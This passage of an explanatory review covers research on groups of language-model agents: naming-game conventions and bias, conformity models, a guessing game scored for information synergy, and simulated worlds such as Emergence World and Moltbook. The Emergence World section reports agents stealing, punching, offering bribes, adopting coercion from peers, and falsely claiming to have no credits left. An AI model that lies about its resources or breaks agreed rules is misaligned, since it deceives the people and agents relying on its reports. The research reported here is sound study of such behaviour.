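Here x_k is the share of agents with memory k, the dot denotes its rate of change, and p_ijk is the probability that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The sum adds up the agents that arrive at k across all possible meetings, and the negative term subtracts those whose memory changes from k to something else.

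The population stops changing when the two sides balance. In nearly all cases this happens only when every agent remembers nothing but one of the two words. To find out whether such an agreement would last, one can disturb it slightly. The disturbance changes roughly as

$$\epsilon(t) \approx \epsilon(0)\,e^{\lambda t}$$

where λ is a number computed from the stored probabilities. If λ is negative the disturbance dies out, and if it is positive the disturbance grows and the agreement collapses.

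For agreement on "White" and "African", the preprint gives Llama 3.1 λ values of 0.43 and −0.45, so only "African" can last in a large Llama population. GPT-4o has negative values for both words (−0.62 and −0.92), so a population that had already agreed on "White" would stay there. But a large GPT-4o population that starts with empty memories always ends up at "African", because its starting point lies in that word's basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it. Chance can move a small population into the other basin, but this practically never happens in a large one.

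The equation also accounts for some exceptions. For example, large Llama populations never fully agreed on "less" or "more", and both values of λ are positive for this pair.

Flint and colleagues use "collective misalignment" in their title to mean a mismatch between what agents prefer individually and what their group settles on. They do not claim that either word is the better outcome, or that the groups acted against human values.

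### Whose bias is it?

The claim that no member has the population's bias holds only if a member's bias means its first choice. A single instance tends to return to M after two failures, and anyone can measure this tendency by giving a lone model a made-up history. The simulations in the group-size study depend on this, since all their probabilities came from one model at a time.

This matters for whether the bias is emergent. It was unspecified, because nothing in the prompt favours M. It was almost certainly unrewarded too, at least directly, since developers have no obvious reason to reward M over Q. But it only partly passes the test of being absent when one instance runs alone. A lone instance shows the uneven tie-break if it has the right history, although it would normally acquire that history only by playing with others. The group amplifies this tendency from 56% to an outcome of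 nearly 100%.

Collective bias is less mysterious than it sounds, but it matters for testing. A developer who tested Llama 3 for bias by asking it the same question thousands of times, each time with an empty memory, would conclude that it had no preference between Q and M. Yet a population of the same model would choose M every time. Testing the model's response to every possible history would reveal the problem, but that is feasible only in a game this small. For agents that do real work, running them as a group may be the only practical test.

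### Do the models recognise the game?

Language models' training data probably includes writing about coordination games, and perhaps about the naming game itself. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may simply be repeating what they learned from this material. They showed 14 models a description of the game, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory. Most models recognized a coordination game and identified repeating the same move as the best choice after a match. Fewer correctly predicted that the whole population would converge.

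Ashery and colleagues had already replaced the letters with random strings and rewritten the prompt as a story and as a list of bullet points, and a biased consensus appeared each time. These checks show that the result does not depend on particular wording, but they do not rule out that the models recognised the game, because, as Barrie and Törnberg point out, a model can recognise a game's structure whatever names are used.

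The original team, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They asked several models whether the prompt described one opponent or a population, and every response was one opponent. So the models apparently did not connect the prompt with the literature on naming games, which mostly concerns large populations. The team also argues that if agents followed the models' advice to lock in the first successful name, different pairs would lock in different names, which would prevent global agreement.

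Llama 3.1's choices support this last point. An agent that had matched on M and then met a partner playing Q switched to Q 84% of the time, so it was clearly not locked in. But this does not rule out leakage either, because "repeat a success and copy your partner after a failure" is also a well-known strategy that a model could have learned from books. Flint Ashery and colleagues add that a memorised script could not explain why committed minorities succeed. That holds for a script that fixes the final outcome, but agents that copy their partners after a failure would also give way to a stubborn minority.

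Recognition could therefore explain how the agents coordinate. It explains the bias much less well, because no textbook recommends M over Q, and the preferred word differs between models presumably trained on much of the same literature. The bias may still come from the training text, through statistical associations with particular letters or words.

Barrie and Törnberg also object that the code made agreement trivial, because agents that matched discarded their other names. Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that this rule is a standard part of the game. The group-size study further weakens the objection, because most of its simulated populations still agreed when agents forgot only their oldest interaction, whether or not they had just matched.

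A better test would use a game no model could have read about, or a model whose training text the researchers controlled. People can have the same problem. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the outcome theory predicts.

### Newer models

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and have long since been overtaken. The closest evidence on newer models comes from *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and members of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. In its experiment, unlike in the naming game, each agent sees the current opinion of every other agent, has no memory and earns no points for matching. The agent then states which of two opinions it supports. Because agents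 can see everyone's opinion, the setup is closer to OpenAI's message board, where agents could see what many others were doing.

For almost all combinations of model and opinion, one formula described an agent's choice:

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big\{1 + \tanh[\beta(m + h)]\big\}$$

P is the probability of choosing opinion A. The balance of opinion, m, runs from −1 (all other agents support B) to 1 (all other agents support A). β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own leaning towards A.

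With illustrative values of β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent chooses A 60% of the time when the others are evenly split, but only 6% of the time when 90% of them support B (m = −0.8). A population that starts near agreement on B will therefore tend to stay there, even though each agent leans towards A. For β = 2, this can happen as long as h is below about 0.27. With a stronger leaning, the population always returns to A. By this measure, groups of Gemma 3 27B agents could get stuck in this way on more than 60 of 100 opinion pairs, compared with about 60 for the Gemini model and about 30 for the OpenAI model.

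Temporary pressure can have a lasting effect on a population's opinions, even though no agent remembers anything. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary Gemma agents that had favoured "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". The ordinary agents changed sides and did not change back after the stubborn ones left. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

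Newer models also show conformity and tipping points. De Marzo and colleagues found that more advanced models follow the majority more closely, which suggests the problem could grow. Their study does not show whether newer models develop a bias from a neutral start, as in the naming game. This is because the groups that settled on a position against their own leaning had either started with a majority for that position or come under outside pressure.

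Both lines of research also measured quick answers. De Marzo and colleagues turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum, and the naming-game prompts asked for the answer before the reason, even with QwQ, a model trained to reason at length. Agents in real use often reason before they act, which could change the outcome in either direction. For example, a model that reasons about the naming game might decide to play whichever name comes first in the alphabet. If every copy made the same decision, they would agree from the first interaction, so the convention would not be a product of their interactions.

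## How a guessing game tests whether agents form more than a collection

In the naming game, identical agents can succeed by all making the same choice. Riedl used a game in which this almost never works. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot talk to one another, see one another's numbers or find out how many are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

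Suppose ten agents must each pick a number so that the total is 137. If they all pick 13, the total is 130, which is too low. If they all pick 14, it is 140, which is too high. Agents that all change their numbers in the same way could alternate between these totals forever. They would win if three picked 13 and seven picked 14, but the feedback doesn't show which agents should pick which number. Psychologists devised this game, which they call group binary search, and found that human groups can solve it by developing different roles. Riedl used it to look for synergy, which is information that agents carry only jointly.

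### Three prompts

Riedl ran 600 games with groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents, 200 games in each of three randomised conditions. In the plain condition, the prompt contained the rules, the agent's own past guesses with the feedback, and advice to start with binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona condition added a short description of a character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music.

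The last condition kept the personas and added an instruction to consider what the other agents might guess and whether they were playing roles, such as guessing high or low. Each agent was told to adjust its own guess to complement theirs. Riedl calls this the theory-of-mind condition, after the psychological term for reasoning about what others think. One agent in this condition reasoned that if anyone else picked 9 or 10, its own guess of 8 would cover the lower part of the range.

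In 7,150 preliminary games, each extra member lowered a group's odds of winning by about 8%. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes a model's choices more random, increased the odds by about 50%. Some groups may therefore win by luck, when random variation happens to make their members act differently from one another, so a win alone does not show that the agents coordinated.

### Information in bits

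Measuring synergy requires a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Information theory starts from surprise. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so heads on a fair coin has 1 bit and a one-in-eight event has 3. The mutual information between X and Y is the average amount by which knowing X reduces the surprise of Y:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\left[\log_2\frac{1}{p(y)} - \log_2\frac{1}{p(y \mid x)}\right]$$

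Here p(x,y) is the probability that X = x and Y = y, and p(y|x) is the probability that Y = y given that X = x.

If Y is a fair coin toss and X is a perfect report of it, the surprise falls from 1 bit to 0, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If X has nothing to do with the toss, the mutual information is 0. If X is right three times in four, a correct report reduces the surprise by 0.585 bits and a wrong one increases it by 1 bit. The mutual information is then the average reduction, 0.75 × 0.585 − 0.25 × 1, or about 0.19 bits.

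### Splitting what two agents reveal

Two agents may reveal the same thing about an outcome, different things, or something that only appears when their information is put together. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way of separating these cases. They split the information that X₁ and X₂ jointly give about Y into four parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

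R is redundant information, which either source gives alone. U₁ and U₂ are unique to one source, and S is synergy. What each source gives alone is the sum of its redundant and unique parts:

$$I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2$$

The standard example of pure synergy is the exclusive-or. X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits, and Y is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

| X₁ | X₂ | Y | Probability |
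|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

If X₁ is 0, Y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the same is true if X₁ is 1. So X₁ alone gives 0 bits about Y, as does X₂. Together they determine Y, which gives 1 bit. Since no part can be negative, R, U₁ and U₂ must all be 0, and the whole bit is synergy. If both sources were copies of Y, each would give 1 bit alone and the two together would still give only 1 bit, all of it redundant.

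Most cases are less clear-cut, because there are three equations and four unknowns. Solving them requires a separate rule for R, and researchers disagree about which rule is best. Suppose a prize is behind door A, B or C with equal probability. One agent knows whether it is behind B, and another knows whether it is behind C. Each agent alone provides 0.92 bits of information about the prize's location, and together they provide 1.58. Williams and Beer compare the agents separately for each possible outcome and average the smaller amounts. Their rule gives 0.58 bits of redundancy, 0.33 unique to each agent and 0.33 of synergy. A simpler rule sets R to the smaller of the two agents' totals, 0.92, which leaves no unique information and 0.67 bits of synergy. The second rule therefore gives twice as much synergy for agents with the same knowledge.

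Riedl uses the first rule for the main results and the second as a check, and describes the second as more conservative about synergy. The equations imply the opposite. Solving them for S gives

$$S = I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_1;Y) - I(X_2;Y) + R$$

so a larger R always means a larger S.

### When a group predicts its own future

Riedl applies this decomposition from one round to the next. For each pair of agents, their current guesses are the sources and their next guesses are the outcome. The pair's score is the synergy between the two sources, and the group's score is the median over its 45 pairs.

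Another score uses the whole group. It comes from Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, and compares how well a group-level quantity V predicts its own future with how well the members predict it separately:

$$\Psi = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

In the guessing game, V is the group's error (the total of the guesses minus the target), and X_k is how far agent k's guess is above or below an equal share of the target. A positive Ψ means that the group's current error carries more information about its next error than the sum of what each member's X_k carries separately.

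Rosas and colleagues illustrate the idea with a row of random bits. At each step every bit changes at random, except that the row tends to keep its parity, meaning whether the number of 1s is odd or even. If the parity stays the same 90% of the time, the current parity provides 0.53 bits of information about the next parity, while any single bit provides none, so Ψ is 0.53. Anyone who knew all the bits could calculate the parity, and "emergent" here means only that no single bit carries the information.

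A positive score is sufficient for emergence in this sense but not necessary. The score subtracts information shared by all members once for each member. If ten agents always moved together and each one's guess perfectly predicted the next group error, Ψ would be 1 − 10 = −9. Rosas and colleagues found this problem in a simulated flock of ten birds. The score was positive when the birds avoided one another moderately, but not when they avoided one another very little, because each bird's position then revealed too much about the centre of the flock. They treat a score that isn't positive as inconclusive.

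Agents can also produce a positive score without considering one another. Suppose three agents guess high or low at random, the total is too high if at least two guess high, and all three then follow the feedback by moving the other way. The group's error predicts its next error perfectly, so it gives 1 bit of information about it. Each agent's guess agrees with the majority three times in four, so it gives only 0.19 bits. Ψ is therefore 1 − 3 × 0.19 = 0.43. This counts as synergy by definition, but it arises because the game adds up the guesses and reports the result to everyone.

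### Removing false synergy

Short games cause a further problem, because unrelated events often look related in a small sample. If two people each toss a coin twice, the chance that both get one head and one tail is one in four. When that happens, one coin appears to predict the other perfectly, based on those tosses alone. On average, two unrelated coins appear to share 0.25 bits of information after two tosses.

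The guessing games are also short. A ten-round game has only nine steps from one round to the next. To make the most of these steps, Riedl reduces each guess to "high" or "low", but calculating the pairwise score still requires estimating the probabilities of 16 combinations (four for the current round times four for the next).

The main correction calculates the same score on shuffled versions of each game and subtracts their median from the real game's score. Shuffled games are just as short, so they should contain a similar amount of false synergy. One kind of shuffle swaps guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps the total but destroys any lasting roles. Another moves blocks of two rounds to new positions. Riedl's main text says this second shuffle disrupts the alignment between agents, but the procedure in the appendix moves all the agents' rounds together. A higher score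 in the real game than in these shuffled versions shows that the order of rounds matters, which could also happen if agents simply follow the feedback.

Riedl therefore added a comparison with simulated players that follow binary search and ignore each other. Groups of them win only if the target is divisible by the number of players. Subtracting their behaviour from that of the real agents most directly addresses the problem with the three obedient agents. Other versions of the analysis remove each agent's steady upward or downward trend.

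### What the GPT-4.1 groups did

The table gives the main results by condition. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. Researchers usually take values below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

| Measure | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Ψ above zero after correction (p-value) | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
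| Three agents jointly predict the next group error (p-value) | 0.97 | 0.85 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Riedl concludes that groups in all three conditions have the capacity for emergence. The evidence from Ψ is statistically strong, but the effect is small. After the correction for trends, the median was 0.07 bits, compared with about 1 bit in total for the group's error. About 3.5% of the groups passed the test individually, no more than expected by chance, so the result depends on pooling many slight differences. The pairwise score was more convincing, with 32% of groups passing overall. That fell to 20% when Riedl used the simpler redundancy rule and a different correction for small samples.

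By both measures, the evidence for synergy was weakest among the agents that had to think about the others. Unlike in the other groups, any three of these agents' guesses together revealed a good deal about where the group would go next. But adding the third agent to the most informative pair gained almost nothing, so the information was largely redundant. Riedl attributes this to the agents aligning themselves with the group's shared feedback. The agents also differed from one another more consistently, with some guessing higher than others throughout a game. Riedl's claim that a prompt can turn a mere aggregate into a collective is therefore based on this combination of alignment and stable roles, not on a higher synergy score.

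It is less clear which condition had the most genuine coordination, because the answer changes with the method. Riedl repeated the pairwise analysis with guesses sorted into three levels instead of two. With the simulated players as the baseline, only the groups that thought about others showed synergy (p = 0.025, compared with 0.999 for plain and 0.896 for personas). With the correction for trends, the plain and persona groups clearly showed synergy, but the groups that thought about others did not (p = 0.991). Riedl considers the simulated players the stricter test and attributes the negative result under the trend correction to a lack of data. This is plausible, since three levels give 81 combinations to estimate, but the same lack of data affects the result Riedl prefers.

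### Other models

Riedl also tested four other models, with 100 groups per model and condition.

| Model | Wins, plain | Wins, personas | Wins, personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

All four models won more often with personas than without. Adding the instruction to think about others helped only Llama 70B, and that two-point gain could easily be chance. The choice of personas does not seem to matter, since Riedl found no sign in the GPT-4.1 games that any one persona, or a more varied mix, affected a group's success.

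The three larger models showed evidence of synergy in most tests. Gemini's Ψ, for example, was clearly positive in the two conditions with personas but not in the plain one. Llama 8B's results were weaker and less consistent, and most of its groups kept swinging between too high and too low. Yet its agents differed significantly from one another in 80–92% of groups, about as often as those of the larger models, so differences between agents are evidently not enough for synergy if they do not fit together.

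Qwen3 agents often got stuck in their reasoning. An agent would note that 8 had been too low and 9 too high, conclude that no whole number could be right and reread the instructions, without realising that the other agents had changed their guesses. Some agents considered this but could not decide what the others would do next. Riedl added a line telling Qwen3 agents to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered it more than once. This helped, but it also told the Qwen3 groups when to keep the same guess, which is an important part of coordinating in this game.

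### Does synergy help a group win?

The prompts changed how the GPT-4.1 agents coordinated, but the share of games won did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

Comparing groups by their level of synergy is difficult because winning ends the game. Unsuccessful groups play longer and have more time to develop structure, so synergy could look harmful even if it helped. Riedl therefore measured synergy over the first ten rounds only and adjusted for the roughly 23% of groups that had finished by then. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both were more likely to win (p = 0.014). This makes sense because agents in the guessing game need to pursue the same total while making different contributions to it.

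Riedl also tested whether the instruction to think about others improved performance by increasing synergy. The effect was small and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). It is also hard to reconcile with the results from the full games, in which that condition had the fewest groups with significant pairwise synergy. Riedl acknowledges that linking synergy to performance is difficult, partly because they develop together.

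### People in the same game

Riedl's scores have no human reference point, but *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares the behaviour of models and humans more directly. It repeats a 2011 human experiment with models, using the same targets and group sizes. Each group played ten games of up to 15 rounds. In five games, the players learned how far off the total was, and in the other five, only whether it was too high or too low. The table shows the percentage of games won, with the models reasoning step by step before each guess.

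| Players | Feedback | People | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | Size of error | 98 | 98 | 100 | 77 | 48 |
| 2–3 | High or low | 86 | 100 | 95 | 89 | 95 |
| 4–7 | Size of error | 64 | 80 | 72 | 12 | 4 |
| 4–7 | High or low | 48 | 100 | 56 | 56 | 76 |
| 10–17 | Size of error | 50 | 30 | 45 | 0 | 5 |
| 10–17 | High or low | 35 | 45 | 30 | 10 | 15 |

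Maini and colleagues conclude that the models generally did worse than people. This is true of the large groups, and of Gemini and Llama when they knew the size of the error. But in groups of up to seven with only high-or-low feedback, all four models won more often than people did. Results were mixed in the games closest to Riedl's, with at least ten players and the same feedback, and each figure for those games comes from only 20 games.

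More precise feedback should make the game easier, and for people it did. For Gemini and Llama it often made things worse, because the agents overreacted. If a total is 20 too high and each of ten agents lowers its guess by 20, the total falls by 200. Maini and colleagues measured this by fitting a line to how much the total changed after an error of a given size. A slope of −1 would correct the error exactly. People averaged −0.77, a slight underreaction, and the models −1.39. If a group always followed its line, with slope s, its error would develop as

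$$e_{t+1} = (1+s)\,e_t$$

If the error started at 20, it would go to 4.7 and then 1.1 in the average human group. In the average model group, it would go to −7.7, 3.0 and then −1.2, which is not much slower. But in Llama groups of two or three, which have a slope of −1.86 when reasoning step by step, it would go to −17, 15 and then −13. These swings are the volatility in the paper's title.

The action bias is the models' habit of changing their guess in almost every round, even when the group is close to the target. People changed theirs less as the group approached the target, especially in larger groups. Some kept the same number for a whole game, and when players knew the size of the error, the share who did so rose from 4% in small groups to 12% in medium and 19% in large ones. No model agent did this. Keeping the same number is useful because fewer guesses change at once. If eight of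 the ten players trying to reach 137 keep their numbers, the other two can search for the remainder with much less interference.

People also improved with practice, needing about 0.9 fewer rounds with each new game over five games with high-or-low feedback, while the models showed no clear improvement. Maini and colleagues told agents in small groups to develop a consistent role that differed from the others'. This increased the average number of rounds in five of six comparisons, even though the agents also received the group's total. Mixing different models in one group made behaviour more varied but did not improve results.

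Training had more effect. Maini and colleagues used GRPO to reward a small Qwen model for keeping its previous guess when it gave a coherent reason. The probability that it kept its guess rose from near 0 to nearly 100%, and versions with intermediate probabilities often won the most games. This is expected, since a group tends to overshoot if every agent changes its guess and never corrects its error if none do. This time, however, the training directly rewarded the agents' steadiness.

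Maini and colleagues did not measure synergy, so it is unknown whether the human groups had more of it. Applying Riedl's scores to the human games would show whether 0.07 bits is a little or a lot. The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may change their guesses less often.

### Choosing the parts and the whole

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue that researchers should call a system emergent only if it has synergistic information about an outcome that matters. They acknowledge that a synergy score depends on choices the theory does not determine: what counts as a part, which outcome to use, how far ahead to predict and how to measure redundancy. They recommend justifying these choices in advance and testing alternatives.

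In the guessing game, the group's error is an obvious choice for V because it determines whether the group wins. Riedl also tried the pattern that accounted for most of the variation in the guesses. For OpenAI's agents in July 2026, no choice is as obvious. V could be the number of messages on the board, the number of servers the agents had reached or their progress in understanding the grader, and each might give a different answer. The roughly 1,200 agents also form about 719,000 pairs, and most pairs would have far too little comparable data because the agents did not make the same simple choice round after round.

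The number of possible parts grows so fast that a full decomposition is impractical with six or more sources. Even ten agents are too many, so Riedl works with pairs and triplets. But pairs can miss synergy entirely. For example, if an outcome depends on whether three random bits contain an odd or even number of 1s, knowing any two of the bits gives no information about the outcome.

Synergy is also common in things that nobody would call a collective of agents. Riedl and Rosas discuss *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), which found synergy between components inside a single language model, mostly in its middle layers. The row of random bits also has synergy, so a positive score is not evidence that a group has goals.

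Riedl's clearest sign of coordination, alignment combined with stable roles, appeared where agents had been prompted to do something very similar. The prompt mentioned guessing higher or lower and included an instruction to complement the group, so it partly specified the behaviour. The agents still had to work out who would take which role. The plain groups had no such instruction, but their synergy is also the easiest to explain as a response to the shared feedback. Every group instructed to think about others also had personas, so it is unclear whether the instruction would have worked alone. Running the game without personas, and with an instruction that mentions other players but not roles, would show how much of the coordination the agents supply themselves.

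## What agents do in open-ended shared worlds, and how much of it is imitation

An agent in Riedl's guessing game can only pick a number. Other researchers have put agents in worlds where they can build, trade, vote, fight or preach, and where the group has no single goal. Behaviour in these worlds is much richer and much harder to interpret. Language models are trained on many accounts of towns, governments and religions, so a group of agents that sets up a town council may just be imitating descriptions from their training data.

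*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) traces this kind of experiment back to Smallville, a simulated town that Stanford researchers filled with agents in 2023 and ran for up to seven simulated days. In 2024, the company Altera AI ran larger populations in Minecraft for four hours, in an experiment called Project Sid. The agents took up specialised roles and spread a religion.

### Coordination through traces

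Agents in a shared world can coordinate without sending one another messages, by changing their surroundings and responding to changes that others have made. Biologists call this stigmergy. Harvard's engineering school describes it as the technique ants and termites use to build complex structures. Ants also use it to find food. An ant returning with food leaves a trail of scent, and other ants follow the trail and add to it, so the scent on a good route gets stronger.

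Language-model agents can do the same with files. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, task queues and code repositories, where one agent saves a program and another reads and extends it. OpenAI's agents mostly used their board for direct messages, but at least one of them adopted the mailbox convention by copying someone else's mailbox.

*Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (Jones and Hauert, 2026) describes the smallest recent example, with three agents. They had very short prompts, no memory between turns, a way to send messages, and a shared store of text that constantly decayed, so text survived only if an agent kept rewriting it. The agents cooperated, worked out ways to manage the store, and produced stories that changed over time.

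The agents' storage management is a more interesting result than their stories. Language models write stories with little prompting, so it is unsurprising that three of them with a shared notebook did. Decaying text is a problem specific to this world, and the agents had to notice it before they could deal with it.

### Machines that outlast their makers

Pal, Wang and Buehler's *SwarmWorld* (2026), from MIT, applies stigmergy to engineering. According to Envisioning's summary, also titled *SwarmWorld* (2026), the researchers put hundreds of initially identical agents into a spatial world with a fixed set of materials and actions. Each agent sees only what is near it and can propose a structure and write a controller, a program that operates the structure. A simulator with fixed rules then determines whether the structure works. Finally, the researchers remove the agents and expose what the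 agents built to disturbances that none of them had seen.

An invented example shows how technology could accumulate in such a world. One agent builds a pump and writes a controller that starts it when the water rises. A second agent reads the controller and runs it on its own pump. A third finds the first pump broken and repairs it. The agents do all this without speaking to each other. After the researchers remove all three, the simulator floods the area to test whether the pumps work without them.

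The agents had no assigned roles, but over time they divided into explorers, builders, caretakers and coordinators, and they changed roles as the society's technology matured. They often built things together. They also reused one another's controllers by running them, which Envisioning distinguishes from copying them. Most reuse began when an agent came across an existing structure, and communication led to it less often. The writer Stephen Downes (2026) quotes the paper's description of the mature society as "neither a globally synchronized collective nor a collection of independent agents". The society consisted of lasting neighbourhoods, with a few local hubs and some agents that connected neighbourhoods.

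Pal and colleagues compared these societies with best-of-N search, in which N agents work in isolation and the researchers keep the best result. The societies developed a broader and more resilient range of technologies, but isolated search remained competitive at producing the single strongest artefact. The researchers call this mixed result "a bounded form of swarm advantage".

Isolated search is a demanding opponent when only the best result counts. If each agent finds an outstanding design with probability p, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is

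$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If 100 agents work separately and each has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%. A society of 100 that settles early on one popular design may try fewer ideas and do worse. The society has the advantage when the work needs many agents for a long time, because isolated agents can't maintain one another's machines. The result for breadth would be most impressive if the comparison pooled everything the isolated agents built, since 100 agents inventing separately would also produce a varied collection.

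The models could have learned the roles of explorer, builder and caretaker from histories of frontier towns or from video games. But an agent that switches from building to maintenance because the area is full of other agents' machines is responding to what those agents did. The simulator also limits imitation, because a pump built from a half-remembered design won't move water just because its description sounds convincing.

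### Five towns

Emergence AI, which Fortune calls an enterprise AI startup (Angelo, 2026), built a world that looks far more like a human one. Akkil and colleagues work for the company, and their study introduces its simulation platform, so the company has an interest in striking results. It has released prompts, settings and logs, which should allow others to check the results.

Each of the five parallel worlds had ten agents and more than 40 locations, including a town hall, a library and a police station. The agents had three kinds of lasting memory, more than 120 tools, and roles such as scientist, engineer or conflict mediator. They needed energy to stay alive and could propose laws, which passed with 70% of the vote. The rules forbade theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the tools included ones for punching an agent, stealing its credits and setting fire to a building.

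Emergence AI ran five worlds that were the same at the start except for the models running the agents. Four worlds each used a single model. The fifth mixed three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two GPT-5-mini agents and two Claude agents. Over 15 days the company measured eleven things, including survival, crime, voting, exploration, public writing, relationships and inequality. The table combines the paper's figures with the crime counts in the company's announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

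| World | Agents alive at the end (of 10) | Crimes | New articles in the constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 (237 in the paper) | 15 | 12 |

The Grok agents were all dead within about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents lasted up to seven, and died because they did not do what survival required. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), a magazine feature, writes that "the result each time was chaos", which is hard to square with the Claude world. That world had faults of its own, though. Its agents approved 98% of what they voted on, and they told the most lies that the company could confirm. Typically an agent announced that it had no credits left and would soon shut down, while the ledger showed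 that it had some. (The 18 cases exclude 11 more that belonged to experiments the agents had declared.)

The two crime figures for the mixed world differ by nearly half, although both documents describe one representative run. The figures may come from different runs, or the documents may count crimes differently.

### Did the agents corrupt one another?

The company's announcement reports that Claude agents, which were peaceful among themselves, adopted "coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed world, and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. The effect looks very small in the paper's figures. The two Claude agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent. The paper doesn't count intimidation as a crime, so its figures may understate the coercion, but three violations by one agent in one run are weak evidence that a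 norm spread.

The Grok agents changed much more, breaking the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own world and 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to the influence of a law-abiding majority. But when they praise the Claude agents for staying productive in the mixed world, they call the same population a "high-violation majority". The first description fits better, since two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations there. Retaliation could also explain the difference in Grok's behavior. An agent that punches back will punch more often among nine others like it, so the violence in the Grok world may have escalated before everyone died.

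Crime in the mixed world rose quickly and then levelled off, which the paper interprets as a possible sign of saturation or growing restraint. According to the announcement, crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died. This left fewer agents to commit crimes, so growing restraint seems unnecessary to explain the change.

The three Gemini agents in this world are better evidence that something besides the model matters. Flora broke the rules in 7.8% of its actions, Mira in 3.1% and Anchor in 0.6%. They shared a model and a town but had different roles, so the gaps in their rates could come from their dealings with others or from their instructions.

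Much of the agents' political activity produced no result. In the Grok world, they offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered five bribes. Across all five worlds, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed vote trades and no completed bribes, and the recipient in one of those trades publicly repudiated it and refunded the payment. In the mixed world, the town hall marked a proposal to create a new agent called Lux as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors still spent several days preparing for its arrival and published a welcome letter. Agents could also add tools to the world by writing code, but they added only two across all five worlds and used them nine times in total.

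This is roughly what one would expect from models that can imitate political language. A few episodes are harder to explain as imitation. On day 12, a Claude agent named Lovely published an analysis of 2,110 logged actions, cited four earlier papers by agents in the same world and registered four predictions for later scoring. The analysis copied the style of academic writing, but its data and the papers it cited existed only in that world.

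### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026 to AI agents only. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) explains that most of its members have other jobs, such as personal assistant or coding agent. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days, and the site's front page later listed 2.8 million.

The agents seemed to discuss their own consciousness, start a religion called Crustafarianism, write manifestos against humanity and invent a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

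*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts the findings that discredited this picture. The security company Wiz found Moltbook's database unprotected, and its records showed that about 17,000 human accounts were behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media reported that the same vulnerability let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most famous screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist.

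None of this says how many of the remaining posts were the agents' own. Li, who works at Tsinghua University's School of Economics and Management, tried to find out from their timing. Most agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, a program that wakes an agent every four hours or more to look at the site and decide whether to post. A person can prompt an agent at any time. Li therefore measured how irregular each agent's posting was:

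$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the intervals between posts}}{\text{average interval}}$$

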